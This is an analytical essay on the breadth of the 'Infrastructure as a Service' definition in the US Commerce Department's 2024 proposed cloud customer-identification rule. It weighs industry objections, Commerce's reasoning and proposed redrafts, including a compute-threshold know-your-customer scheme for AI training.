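# Is the definition of "Infrastructure as a Service" in the US Commerce Department's cloud customer-identification rule too broad?

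## What the rule proposed and how it defined the services covered

Cloud computing means renting computing resources over a network, and the industry classifies it by how much of the system the customer manages. With Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), the customer rents processing, storage or networks and runs software it chooses on them. A small retailer that rents a virtual server, installs Linux on it and runs its own stock database is an IaaS customer. With Platform as a Service (PaaS), the customer rents a managed environment and uses the provider's tools to build or run applications there. A programmer who uploads the code for a restaurant-booking app and leaves the servers and operating system to the host is using PaaS. With Software as a Service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished application over the internet, such as web email.

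In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that American infrastructure as a service (IaaS) providers identify their foreign customers, much as banks do, and report some foreign training of large AI models. The proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), defines a provider as any US person that offers an "IaaS product", so its scope depends on what that term covers. Commerce defined the term broadly, and trade associations objected that it covered services nobody in the industry calls IaaS.

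### Two executive orders

The definition of an IaaS product predates the proposed rule and appears in section 5(e) of *Executive Order 13984*, which President Trump (2021) issued on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office that term. He found that foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them, and moving to new ones before investigators could get the records. Section 1 gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations requiring IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders, and allowed for exemptions. Section 2 called for "special measures", a power to forbid or restrict accounts from particular foreign jurisdictions or for particular foreign persons with a record of abuse.

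Commerce missed the deadline. In September 2021 it published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Department of Commerce, 2021), an advance notice, which is a request for views before an agency drafts a rule. The only question under the heading "Definitions" was about the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, not about what should count as an IaaS product. Another question, about customer records, mentioned "virtual private network products" in a parenthesis as a type of IaaS product. Such products relay a user's traffic, and the ordinary subscriber installs nothing on the relay. The mention is brief, but it suggests that the department already had a broad reading in mind.

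The Department of Commerce received 21 comments. According to its summary, many commenters wanted it to interpret "United States Infrastructure as a Service provider" as broadly as possible, to catch the most malicious activity. Others wanted a narrow interpretation that would exclude companies that sell PaaS or SaaS but not IaaS. Commerce responded that its proposal reflected "consideration of all relevant comments" and kept the order's definition of the product.

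By then there was a second order, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which dealt with AI in general and was revoked on 20 January 2025 (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Its subsections 4.2(c) and (d) concerned the cloud. In his *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden presented them as further record-keeping and reporting requirements under the same cyber emergency.

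The proposed rule draws on two executive orders. The identity checks, the special measures and the exemption from the checks come from the 2021 order. The 2023 order added the reports on AI training and the duty to ensure that foreign resellers check their own customers. Commerce took the penalties, which the 2021 order does not mention, from the statute behind both orders, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign economic dealings in a declared emergency. Commerce applied the 2021 definition to all of these duties, so a definition written with servers rented for cyberattacks in mind also determines who must report a foreign AI training run.

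### The definition, clause by clause

Section 7.301 of the proposed rule repeats the order's definition almost word for word. The definition begins with a product or service "offered to a consumer", including free and trial offerings. "Consumer" is cloud jargon for a customer, which may be a company.

The product must also provide "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources". The list uses "or", so any one of these is enough. The last item is open-ended because Commerce did not propose a definition of "fundamental".

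The customer must also be able to "deploy and run software that is not predefined", a phrase that takes in both applications and operating systems. The word "and" joins this clause to the previous one, so a service has to satisfy both. A rented virtual server does, because it supplies processing and storage and the customer decides what runs on it. An online drive that only holds files supplies storage but fails the software requirement, because the customer runs nothing on it. A program that someone buys and installs on a laptop fails the resource requirement, because the seller supplies no computing resources. Web email runs on the provider's processors, but the provider chose the program, so the plain wording excludes it.

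It is harder to tell whether the definition covers PaaS. The programmer with the booking app has deployed software that the host did not define in advance, which seems to satisfy both halves of the definition's first sentence. The second sentence, though, describes a consumer who "typically" does not run most of the hardware underneath but does control "the operating systems, storage, and any deployed applications". A PaaS customer normally has no control over the operating system. The second sentence can be read in two ways. If it sets a condition, most PaaS is excluded. If "typically" applies to the whole sentence, it only describes the usual case, and PaaS may well be covered.

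The rest of the definition covers both "managed" services, where the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance, and "unmanaged" ones, where the provider only keeps the product available. It also covers both virtual servers that share a physical machine and "dedicated" servers that give one customer the whole machine. This wording makes clear that the definition covers every style of server rental, but it doesn't obviously bring in anything that fails the two-part test.

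### What changed from the 2011 wording

Neither the order nor the proposed text credits a source for the definition, but its ancestry is plain enough. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), itself part of the Commerce Department, had published the standard account of the three service models a decade earlier. Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, wrote the IaaS entry, and long stretches of the order follow it word for word. The differences are small on the page:

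| | Mell and Grance, 2011 | Trump, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | A capability "to provision" resources | A product or service that "provides" them |
| The resources | Processing, storage, networks "and other" resources | Processing, storage, networks "or other" resources |
| The software | "arbitrary software" | "software that is not predefined" |
| Operating systems | "which can include" them | "including" them |
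| What the customer does not control | "the underlying cloud infrastructure" | "typically", "most of the underlying hardware" |
| General marks of a cloud service | Five, all essential | None |

The change in the third row probably matters most, because the new phrase, "not predefined", extends the definition of IaaS toward PaaS. Software is arbitrary if the customer can run almost anything, but it is "not predefined" whenever the provider has not fixed it in advance, even if the provider limits what kinds it will accept. For example, a host that accepts only web applications written in Python does not let its customers run arbitrary software, but the applications they upload are not predefined.

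How far it moves depends on how strictly one read the old phrase "arbitrary software". Simmon (2017), in *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST 800-145*, a draft guide to sorting services into the three models, explained the phrase as many types of the software that people install on a virtual machine or a desktop computer, as opposed to web applications. By that reading, the Python host is clearly outside IaaS. NIST's final guide separates the models by the capability supplied and by the main customers, who are end users for SaaS, developers and deployers for PaaS, and IT operations staff for IaaS. The order's definition has no test based on the main customers.

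The last row of the table shows another way the definition is broader than NIST's. Mell and Grance treat IaaS as a type of cloud service and say every cloud service has five traits: customers help themselves on demand, they reach the service over a network, they share pooled resources, they can scale up or down quickly, and the provider meters what they use. The broader definition doesn't require these traits, so a physical server that one client rents alone for a year can qualify, even if it isn't a "cloud" service in NIST's sense. This was a sensible change for an order aimed at attackers who rent servers, since a dedicated server is as useful to them as a virtual one.

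The departure from NIST's definition has limited significance. Mell and Grance meant their categories for broad comparisons of services, and they wrote that the taxonomy was not meant to "prescribe or constrain" any way of doing business. A regulator is free to define the term differently. But someone who knows the term IaaS from the industry would expect the 2011 meaning, and the 2021 wording is somewhat looser.

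### Commerce's reading

In the preamble to a proposed rule, an agency explains how it reads the text, but the preamble is not part of the regulation. In this preamble, the Department of Commerce called the definition "expansive" and welcomed that because it would let the rule reach a broad range of products that attackers can use. It then said that the term covers "all service offerings" in which the customer has no control over the underlying machines and gets access to them through a contract with another company.

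This sentence differs from the test in section 7.301, which treats lack of control over hardware as a typical feature of IaaS customers. The sentence makes that feature nearly the whole test and omits the requirement that the customer be able to run its own software. Taken literally, it also covers web email, unless "access to this hardware" means more than using a program that runs on it.

Commerce gave three examples of what the definition would capture:

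- content delivery networks (CDNs), which are servers in many places that keep copies of a site's content close to its visitors
- proxy services, which relay internet traffic so that it appears to come from the relay
- domain name resolution, which turns a domain name into the numerical address of a server

Commerce left out domain registration, the business of reserving a domain name, because a registrar provides no processing, storage, network or other fundamental computing resource. This correctly applies the first half of the definition. Commerce did not do the same for the second half, since it did not explain what software the customer of a proxy or a name resolver deploys and runs. It did ask for comment on which categories of product fall within the definition.

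The definition's text came from a president's order directing Commerce to write the rule, so rewriting it in response to complaints would have meant departing from the order's terms. The reading of that text in the preamble was Commerce's own, and the department could have dropped it in a final rule without anyone's permission. Until it did, a provider would have been unwise to ignore the preamble, because Commerce would also have enforced the rule.

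### What a covered provider would have to do

The provider's main duty would be to keep a written Customer Identification Program (CIP), a procedure for establishing who each customer is. At sign-up, the provider would ask every prospective customer for enough information to tell whether that customer, and anyone who substantially controls it or owns at least 25 percent of it, is a US person. US persons would therefore have to answer questions too, but the rest of the rule would not apply to an account once the provider had determined that all of them were US persons.

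Providers would have to collect, at minimum, each foreign customer's and owner's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number, and the internet addresses from which they use or administer the account. Trump's order had also listed national identification numbers, but Commerce left them out as unduly burdensome. Providers would have to verify identity well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about it, using documents or other means, and state in advance what they would do when they could not. They would keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used, and certify their identification programs to Commerce every year.

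A provider would also be responsible for its foreign resellers. Each reseller would need a written CIP that met the same standard, and the provider would have to give it to Commerce within ten days of a request. If a provider knew that a reseller had not fixed the problems the provider had found, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. American resellers would count as providers themselves, but foreign subsidiaries of American providers would not.

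The AI duty, by contrast, applies only to particular transactions. A provider would have 15 days to report after learning of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of computing operations, the expected dates of the training run, and the security arrangements for the finished model. Commerce left the technical threshold for such models to later interpretive rules, so the proposal did not determine how many training runs the duty would cover.

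The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. A willful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Failing to maintain a CIP is among the listed violations, so a company that wrongly decided its product was not IaaS would have risked these penalties.

### The exemption

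A provider could avoid the CIP duty by running an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program (ADP). The provider would watch for "Red Flags" instead of checking identities to a set standard. These include suspicious identity documents, odd account activity, and warnings from a victim or the police. The provider would then respond as the case required, from monitoring the account more closely to closing it. The board or a senior manager would have to approve the program, and the provider would have to keep it up to date.

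A provider with an ADP must apply in writing for the exemption. The Secretary of Commerce decides after consulting the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary weighs whether the program suits the provider's products, how well it detects and responds to Red Flags, and how closely the provider oversees its resellers. Voluntarily helping law enforcement and joining an industry consortium that shares threat data both count in the provider's favor. An exempt provider must still send Commerce an annual notification and report AI training, and it remains subject to the penalties. The Secretary can revoke the exemption at any time.

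The exemption is only a limited remedy for an overbroad definition. The Secretary may exempt a whole type of account as well as a single provider, which could help services that the definition should never have covered. But Trump's order said that the standards for exemption "may include" a finding of good security practice, and the proposed rule changed this to "will include". As drafted, a service could not qualify merely by showing that it posed little risk.

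## The case that the definition is too broad

### Who objected to what

The trade associations that commented on the proposal in April 2024 disagreed about what was wrong with the definition, and several did not object to it. BSA (2024), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, thought the wording was nearly right. It read the definition as already excluding PaaS and SaaS, but wanted Commerce to state the exclusion in the rule.

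The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), objected to covering the CDNs, proxies and domain name resolution services that Commerce had listed in the preamble, arguing that this would exceed the department's legal powers. The Consumer Technology Association, or CTA (2024), asked Commerce to explicitly exclude all three, along with blockchain infrastructure. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted the government to revise or rescind Trump's order, but on the definition he asked only for confirmation that it excludes blockchain networks and "sequencers", which put transactions in order before they go onto a blockchain.

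Other critics of the rule focused on other issues. In a joint letter, CCIA (2024), the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), the Chamber and eight other groups criticized the identity checks and the AI reports but not the definition. The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), complained of overbroad definitions, but its examples were AI terms such as "training run". The Center for Democracy & Technology, or CDT (2024), a civil liberties group, quoted the definition of an IaaS product without objecting to it and argued about privacy instead.

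None of these groups disputed that a rented virtual server is IaaS. They disagreed with Commerce, and to some extent with one another, about which related services should also count.

### The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's argument

The fullest criticism of the definition came from the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud providers, data centers, web hosts and domain name companies, most of them small or medium-sized. It argued that the definition is vague enough to cover almost any online service that lets users enter information, and that Commerce made matters worse by contradicting the definition in the preamble.

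The vagueness complaint is about the phrase "software that is not predefined", because the proposed rule defines neither "software" nor "predefined". The coalition pointed out that NIST, in a catalog of security controls, defines software very broadly, as programs and their associated data. As an example of how far "predefined" could be stretched, it cited the Motion Picture Association, which had told Commerce in 2022 that web hosting and domain registration both meet the definition. The coalition argued that if web hosting meets it, so does every blogging platform, and anyone who wants to start a blog would first have to go through an identity check.

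Lawyers advising companies also read the same words differently. The law firm Wiley, in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud Software and Remote Computing Services*, called the 2021 order's definition "potentially sweeping". It thought the definition might cover some social media applications, and saw no clear line in it between SaaS and other cloud services. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* described the definition as fairly narrow, and took the software clause to exclude companies that offer spreadsheets in the cloud. Their disagreement gives some force to the complaint about undefined terms.

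The coalition's most alarming examples are weaker. It warned that if a service counts as IaaS merely because it can store and transmit code written by users, then every email, messaging and cloud storage service counts too. That is true, but the definition also requires that the customer be able to "deploy and run" the software, and a mail server does not run a program attached to an email. Blogs are a harder case, since some platforms let authors add small programs to their pages. But those programs usually run in the reader's browser, and the definition refers to computing resources "with which" the customer runs software. The natural reading is that the software has to run on the provider's resources.

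The complaint about the preamble is much stronger. A customer of a virtual private network (VPN) chooses settings such as the location of the relay server. A CDN customer chooses which content to copy. The coalition argued that neither customer deploys and runs software, and that neither service therefore meets the definition that Commerce said would cover both. CTA made the same objection and added that customers of these services have no direct control over operating systems, storage or applications.

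The coalition also argued that when a CDN stores a copy of an application, the application is for the website's visitors to use, not the company paying for the CDN. This argument doesn't help much, because a shop that rents a virtual server also runs its website for other people's use, and that is plainly IaaS. The relevant difference is where the code runs. A CDN that only stores copies delivers a file, and any program in the file runs on the visitor's device.

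The coalition accused Commerce of separating domain name registration from resolution without any analysis, although the two are "functionally connected". But Commerce had explained that a registrar supplies no computing resource, which is a good reason to separate them. The coalition had a stronger argument about how companies sell these services. Registrars often include resolution when they sell a name, and they could also count as resellers of services from the registries that run domains such as .com. A registrar could therefore lose the exclusion that Commerce meant it to have. The coalition asked Commerce to state that including resolution does not turn registration into an IaaS product.

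It raised a wider concern about resale, because many online services run on rented servers. It warned that "reseller" might cover a website where people upload résumés, or even one with a comment box. It said the rule did not define the word, but section 7.301 defines a reseller as a person that maintains a "Reseller Account", meaning an account set up to provide IaaS products to someone who will then offer "those products" to others. A résumé site uses servers but does not offer them to anyone. Some doubt remains because the resale may be "in whole or in part", and Commerce did not explain when a service built on rented servers stops being a part of the original product.

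### Eight services under the text and the preamble

The table applies both versions of the test to particular services. The middle column uses the wording of section 7.301, and the right-hand column uses the preamble, where Commerce included every service whose customers contract for access to hardware they do not control. On a "serverless" platform, the customer uploads code and the host runs it when needed, so the customer never manages a server.

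| Service | Under the text | Under the preamble |
|---|---|---|
| Rented virtual server | Covered | Covered |
| Serverless platform | Unclear: customers run their own code but do not control the operating system | Covered |
| CDN that only stores copies | Not covered: customers run nothing on it | Covered by name |
| CDN that also runs customers' code | Unclear: customers run their own code but do not control the operating system | Covered by name |
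| VPN | Not covered: customers only choose settings | Probably covered, as a proxy service |
| Domain name resolution | Not covered: customers only supply records | Covered by name |
| Web hosting | Unclear if customers can upload programs; not covered if they only fill in templates | Probably covered |
| Online spreadsheet | Not covered: the provider chose the program | Covered, if one takes Commerce's sentence literally |

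The two columns conflict outright on the CDN that only stores copies, the VPN, domain name resolution and the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet is the least worrying, since Commerce never named SaaS as a target and probably did not mean to include it. The other three conflicts follow from Commerce's own examples. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noticed the same problem. It argued that customers use proxies and name resolution for predefined tasks, so if those services are IaaS, Commerce might decide that many other cloud services are too. The firm expected this to bring smaller companies under the rule.

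The definition doesn't clearly exclude even the spreadsheet, because some online spreadsheets let users write scripts that run on the provider's servers, and those scripts are software the provider did not define in advance. Calling a spreadsheet infrastructure for that reason would be odd, but the word "predefined" doesn't rule it out. A better argument against it is that, under the definition's second sentence, IaaS customers typically control the operating system.

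The same sentence provides the best argument for leaving out serverless platforms. BSA instead argued that PaaS, including serverless products, is predefined because the customer uses the provider's platform. But the definition is about the software that the customer deploys, and a programmer who uploads a new booking app has deployed software the provider did not define. BSA's conclusion may be right, but its argument doesn't establish it, which makes its request for clearer wording more reasonable.

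CDNs need two rows because the Internet Infrastructure Coalition described only one kind. It said that CDN customers cannot "in any meaningful way" deploy and run software, which is correct for a network that only stores copies of pages and images. But some CDN companies also run code that their customers write, as Cloudflare does with Workers and Fastly does with Compute, so CTA's claim that no CDN lets customers run their own software is wrong. These products are much closer to a serverless platform than to a store of copies, and if the definition covers serverless platforms, it covers them as well.

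This reply supports only part of what Commerce wrote. The department said that the definition captures "content delivery networks" because customers don't control the hardware, and it didn't mention code. A defensible version would cover a CDN only where customers can run their own programs on it. Even that version could affect many customers who never run any. The test is whether the customer "is able to" run software, so if every account includes the feature, a small newspaper that only wants its photographs to load faster is arguably an IaaS customer.

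### The "informational materials" argument

CCIA also objected on legal grounds. The rule rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which bars the president from using its powers to regulate, directly or indirectly, the movement of "information or informational materials" across borders in any format. CCIA cited a 1994 congressional report to show that Congress wanted to protect activities "incident to the flow of information". It argued that CDNs, proxies and name resolvers all help to carry content, so regulating them indirectly regulates the content's movement.

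The Internet Infrastructure Coalition similarly argued that identity checks make it more expensive to serve foreign customers, and that the extra cost burdens the information those customers send and receive.

If added cost is enough to breach the limit, though, the argument also applies to rented virtual servers, the most ordinary kind of IaaS. They too hold websites and send their pages abroad, and identity checks would make them more expensive. The checks would then be unlawful for these servers as well, and narrowing the definition would not solve the problem. A court could accept that conclusion, but it would be ruling against the whole program rather than against an overbroad definition.

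A case about TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, offers CCIA better support. In 2020 Commerce tried to use IEEPA to stop companies from providing TikTok with services in the United States, including hosting and content delivery. A federal district court blocked those bans in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), finding that they probably exceeded the act's authority, partly because of the limit on informational materials. So at least one court has treated a ban on delivering content as an indirect ban on the content.

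The identity checks are milder than that. A foreign publisher could still use an American CDN after proving its identity, and Commerce would have no say over what it published. This difference probably matters, but it may not settle the question, because the limit applies to regulation as well as prohibition. A customer that could not or would not prove its identity might also lose the service.

CCIA's argument is strongest against the "special measures", although CCIA did not single them out. If Commerce used one to cut off a foreign news site from American CDNs, the case would look a lot like TikTok's. The same could happen with virtual servers, but a CDN or a name resolver does little except help people reach content, so the conflict would be harder to avoid. A narrower definition would reduce the legal risk but not remove it.

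Both groups also argued that IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the transaction, while the rule would make providers question American customers to find the foreign ones. That objection is to how the checks work, and it would apply equally to a rule that covered only virtual servers.

### The proposed redrafts

BSA proposed the most complete wording, a sentence added to the definition stating that PaaS and SaaS are not IaaS products. It describes PaaS as a service offered "primarily" so that customers can use the provider's own set of software tools, usually together with computing resources that the provider manages. It describes SaaS as letting users connect to and use cloud-based applications over the internet.

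This would exclude online spreadsheets, web email and most serverless platforms. It would probably also exclude web hosting where the customer works mainly with the host's own tools, and perhaps the CDN products that run customers' code. It would not clearly exclude a CDN that only stores copies, a VPN or domain name resolution, because these are not obviously platforms or applications. The clause would settle the questions that the text leaves open, but have less effect on the services that Commerce added in the preamble.

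The word "primarily" might also let a company that rents out servers together with programming tools claim the exclusion by saying that the tools are its main product. BSA defended the exclusion by saying that attackers pose little risk when they use predefined software, but it offered no data. That reason also doesn't fit the AI reports, which depend on the same definition. A foreign company can train a model on a managed machine-learning platform, which is PaaS, and under BSA's clause the platform's owner would not have to report it. BSA did propose a separate rule for AI, which would allow each rule to have its own definition.

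The Internet Infrastructure Coalition preferred to define the two loose terms, "software" and "not predefined". "Software" would mean applications that can execute code capable of harming other systems. It would be "not predefined" only if the customer had complete control over its contents and capabilities, so choosing from a menu of templates, scripts or modules would not count. This second definition would exclude template-based blogs, VPNs and other proxies, and by the same logic domain name resolution and CDNs that only store copies. It would still cover virtual servers, and it would move the wording back toward the "arbitrary software" of NIST's 2011 definition. The definition of "software" would narrow the rule little further, since someone who can write any program can write a harmful one. It would remain unclear whether the rule covers serverless platforms, because the customer writes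 the code but the host limits what it can do.

The coalition also proposed a safe harbor that would go much further. Providers would not have to verify customers' identities for any mass-market IaaS product aimed and priced at individuals and small businesses, as long as they could suspend customers they suspected of breaking the law. This would exempt the cheap virtual servers that anyone can rent with a credit card, and therefore much of what Trump's order targeted.

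CTA proposed excluding services by name. Excluding CDNs, proxies and domain name resolution would directly reverse the preamble's position on them, and a provider could easily tell whether it was exempt. But a list of names would also exempt CDN products that run customers' code, which are the CDN products that most resemble IaaS. Limiting the exclusion to services on which customers cannot run their own programs would solve this.

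CTA asked for blockchain to be excluded, and Voci asked the same for public networks that anyone may join, on the grounds that these networks have no central body able to check identities. If so, the exclusion may be unnecessary, because the rule applies only to a US person that offers a product. A single company can run a sequencer, however, and neither group explained why such a company could not identify its customers.

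## The case for a wide definition

### Commerce's reasoning

Each of the trade associations' redrafts would exclude some services from the rule. Commerce's case for a wide definition depends on how attackers would respond to those exclusions.

The Department of Commerce started from the problem described in Trump's order, that foreign hackers switch servers faster than investigators can follow. Investigators can demand the old provider's records, but these may not show who the customer was. If the hackers rented through a foreign reseller, the reseller may never have asked who they were. Losing track of the hackers also makes it harder for officials to find the victims and help them defend their networks.

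If attackers already change providers routinely, a service without identity checks is an obvious place to go next. Commerce did not state this conclusion, but it explains why the department welcomed an "expansive" definition. Commerce similarly refused to exempt small providers because an attacker who gets unchecked access through one of them could threaten the whole network.

This is a good argument for covering services that can replace one another. An attacker who loses a virtual server can do the same work from a dedicated server, or perhaps from a serverless platform. The argument is weaker for a CDN that only stores copies, or for a proxy, because the attacker can't run a program on either. Attackers may still want these services, but would use them alongside a rented server, not instead of one. Commerce could have argued that these supporting services are dangerous enough to need identity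 checks, but it gave no example of an attacker using any of the three it named.

The argument about replacement also sets no clear limit on which services to cover, since attackers need domain names and email accounts too. When Commerce left out domain registration, it relied on the wording of the definition and said nothing about whether registration was less risky.

Commerce had a simpler legal argument, which was that it had adopted the definition in Trump's order. That is a good answer to anyone who wanted different wording, but it does not justify the three examples in the preamble.

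In public, the department presented the proposal as less ambitious. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), a press release, compared the checks with know-your-customer rules in other industries and described the draft as "consistent with industry and public understanding" of IaaS. The trade associations' comments suggest that the draft was broader than the industry's understanding, at least for proxies and name resolution. Commerce's figures also fit a narrower definition better. It estimated that the rule would directly affect about 25 providers, excluding resellers, in a market that four large companies dominate. That estimate is almost certainly too low if every American CDN, VPN and name resolution company counts. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also complained that the estimate did not match the definition.

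### Film studios and domain names

Commerce had some support from the first round of comments, in which many people asked for the broadest possible reading. Some opposed any exemptions because they thought exemptions would defeat the purpose of Trump's order. Many commenters also wanted easier police access to data from domain registrars and registries, which had become harder to get since the European Union's privacy law took effect. Others asked Commerce to cover only the products that attackers use most.

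The Motion Picture Association (MPA), Hollywood's trade group, wanted the rule to go further than Commerce eventually proposed. TorrentFreak quoted the MPA's comments in an October 2021 news report, *MPA Wants Cryptocurrency Exchanges To Help Identify Online Pirates*. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites an MPA filing that it dates to February 2022, which may be the same document or a later one.

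The studios want to find out who runs pirate sites. American copyright law already lets them require online services to identify suspected infringers. But the MPA said that site operators "almost always misrepresent their identity" to providers, so a studio may get a false name. If providers had to verify their customers, studios would be more likely to get real names. The proposed rule would probably still have let studios obtain those names, because it restricts outsiders' access to customer records except where the access is lawful.

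This aim explains the MPA's long list of services to cover. The list included web hosts, CDNs, name resolvers, domain registrars and "reverse proxies", which relay traffic between a website and its visitors. It also included payment processors, advertising networks and cryptocurrency exchanges, which do not rent out computing resources but do business with pirate sites and might know who operates them. According to TorrentFreak, the MPA worried that the existing definition was not broad enough, so much of its list makes more sense as a request to change the definition than as an interpretation of it.

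Name resolvers are an odd addition even for the studios' purposes. TorrentFreak pointed out that the companies that run them generally don't have site operators as customers. A company whose resolver answers queries from the public would therefore have no pirate site operator to identify.

The MPA also wanted providers to verify American customers, and to close accounts whose owners gave false details and did not correct them. It treated copyright infringement as malicious cyber activity. The proposed rule defines such activity as an attempt to compromise computer systems, networks or the information on them, and streaming a copied film doesn't obviously fit. Trump's order mentions the theft of intellectual property, but as something foreign hackers do. The studios understandably wanted the records, but piracy is a poor justification for a wide definition in a rule about hacking.

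The three services that Commerce named in its preamble (CDNs, proxies and name resolution) were all on the MPA's list. But Commerce rejected the MPA's view that domain registration is IaaS, and it limited identity verification to foreign customers. In 2022, the MPA also asked for similar checks in a trade agreement with Indo-Pacific countries, according to TorrentFreak's *MPA Wants Stricter Online Identity Checks to Catch Pirates*.

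Rights holders returned to the issue of domain names after Commerce published its proposal. RightsTech's *Rightsholders Want U.S. KYC Proposal to Include Domain Name Services* (2024) reported that prominent rights holders had asked Commerce to add registrars and registries. Ideally, they also wanted domain companies to be required to take down pirate domains, which is unrelated to identifying customers.

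### Identity checks for AI computing

Some researchers and companies support KYC for a different reason. They want to find out who is training the most powerful AI models. Egan and Heim (2023) made this case in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, about three months before Commerce published its proposal. "Compute" is the processing power needed to train and run AI models, and most developers rent it.

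Under their scheme, a provider would have to run full identity checks only on customers whose use passed a threshold, measured in total computing operations. The provider already bills by the hour for each chip, so it can estimate the total without looking at the customer's code or data. It would get warnings when a customer reached, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would cut off access.

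Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of roughly the amount of compute that developers had used to train models such as GPT-4, whose training cost they put at $50 million. That threshold would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. They expected the number to grow as developers used more compute, and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. They also expected few customers to be near it, because most use either far less compute or far more.

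They noted that Trump's order was broader than their scheme because it applied to all IaaS, and suggested combining the two, with "light touch" checks for every IaaS customer and full checks above the threshold. They accepted the wider coverage without defending Commerce's definition or arguing that CDNs or proxies should count as IaaS.

Egan and Heim's own scheme would involve far fewer customers than Commerce's, but it would not be limited to foreign ones. They also thought it might later extend to companies that supply AI chips or train models on their own machines. These companies may not be renting anything out, so Egan and Heim thought the government would probably need a new executive order to include them.

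A compute threshold would make much of the argument about the definition irrelevant to AI. Nobody trains a large model on a VPN, so VPNs would fall below the threshold whether or not they count as IaaS. A managed machine-learning platform would be covered if a customer used enough compute, even though BSA's redraft would exclude it as PaaS. BSA accepted that KYC could play an important role in AI policy if the government aimed it at "the most highly capable models", which is close to Egan and Heim's view.

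Commerce's proposal partly follows this approach, because a provider would have to report only the training of certain large models. A CDN that stores copies of photographs would have nothing to report. But every provider in the identification program would still have to explain on its annual certification form how it detects such training. This would include a VPN company that Commerce regarded as an IaaS provider, even though its service can't be used to train a large AI model.

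However, a threshold would not work against hackers, the rule's original target. A cheap virtual server is enough for many cyberattacks, so any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers would exempt most attackers too. A threshold can work for AI because the largest training runs need thousands of connected chips, and customers usually have to negotiate for them with a sales team. A developer might still avoid it by splitting a project between providers, much as some bank customers break up transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim proposed that providers share information to catch this. Their paper is a good argument for giving the AI duty its own scope, but it doesn't help decide which services the identity checks against hackers should cover.

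### Whether flexible duties make up for a wide definition

A wide definition does less harm if the rule requires little of low-risk services. Commerce could argue that the definition only decides which companies have to consider the risk of abuse, and that the rest of the rule adjusts their obligations to that risk.

The proposal contains much of this flexibility. An identification program would have to suit the provider's size, products and customers. The provider could choose how to verify identities, and could let a customer use a restricted account while verification was pending. An American reseller could adopt its supplier's program instead of writing its own. Commerce expected to give companies a year to comply, and a provider with a good abuse deterrence program (ADP) could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

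Banks already work in a similar way. They must identify all their customers but look more closely at higher-risk ones. A narrow definition leaves some services with no checks, and attackers can move to those services. A wide definition with graduated duties would require every provider to know at least something about its foreign customers.

But even the minimum duties in the proposal aren't very light. A provider with harmless products would still need a written program and an annual certification, and would have to collect the full list of details from every foreign customer, including the internet address, date and time of each access to the account. A web host may well keep such logs already, but many VPN customers pay to avoid having these records kept.

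The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the flexible standard was also too vague to rely on. Commerce wanted providers to form a "reasonable belief" about who their customers were, but did not specify any checks that would guarantee compliance. The coalition predicted that companies that could afford it would collect too much customer information as a precaution, including from Americans, because a provider can't be sure who is foreign without checking everyone. It expected smaller companies to face continued legal uncertainty. It asked for safe harbors, meaning specified steps that would protect a provider from penalties.

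A flexible standard can work if the regulator explains it and helps companies correct their mistakes. Commerce planned to tell providers what was wrong with their programs and give them a reasonable time to fix it. But such a system may need a lot of support, as the banking comparison shows. Egan and Heim noted that the 2024 federal budget allocated $229 million to the Treasury bureau that enforces the banking rules. Commerce put the government's cost for its own program at $409,200, which covered only the staff time to review companies' notifications. The figures it gave for that calculation come to about $1 million. The two budgets are not directly comparable, but nothing in Commerce's estimate suggests that it planned to give companies much guidance.

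The coalition had a stronger case about the exemption. Commerce proposed to exempt providers that followed "security best practices", but in the same notice it asked the public whether any such practices existed that it could use. In response, a think tank called the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) began studying what an ADP might look like, including one that providers could run through a consortium. The coalition wanted the industry to develop and vet these programs before the rule took effect. In 2024, a provider could not know what would earn the exemption. Even a provider that met all the listed requirements could not count on it, because under the proposal the Secretary "may" make the necessary finding but does not have to.

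Commerce could have dealt with most of these complaints by publishing detailed guidance and lowering the minimum duties. Neither would help a VPN company that read the definition, decided the rule did not apply to it, and later found that Commerce disagreed. The company would have no customer-identification program to correct and no exemption.

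## What the evidence shows and what happened to the rule

### How many firms the rule would cover

The Department of Commerce estimated that its rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. For the lower figure, it identified a core group of IaaS providers and assumed that no American company resold their products. For the upper figure, it added the 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau listed as telecommunications resellers in 2020. Commerce acknowledged that most of these companies probably don't resell IaaS, but it counted them all because any of them might.

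The addition is correct, but 1,837 isn't an upper limit. The count omits web hosts and small VPN companies that are neither in the core group nor telecommunications resellers. The rule could therefore cover more than 1,837 firms, even though most of the firms Commerce counted don't belong in the count.

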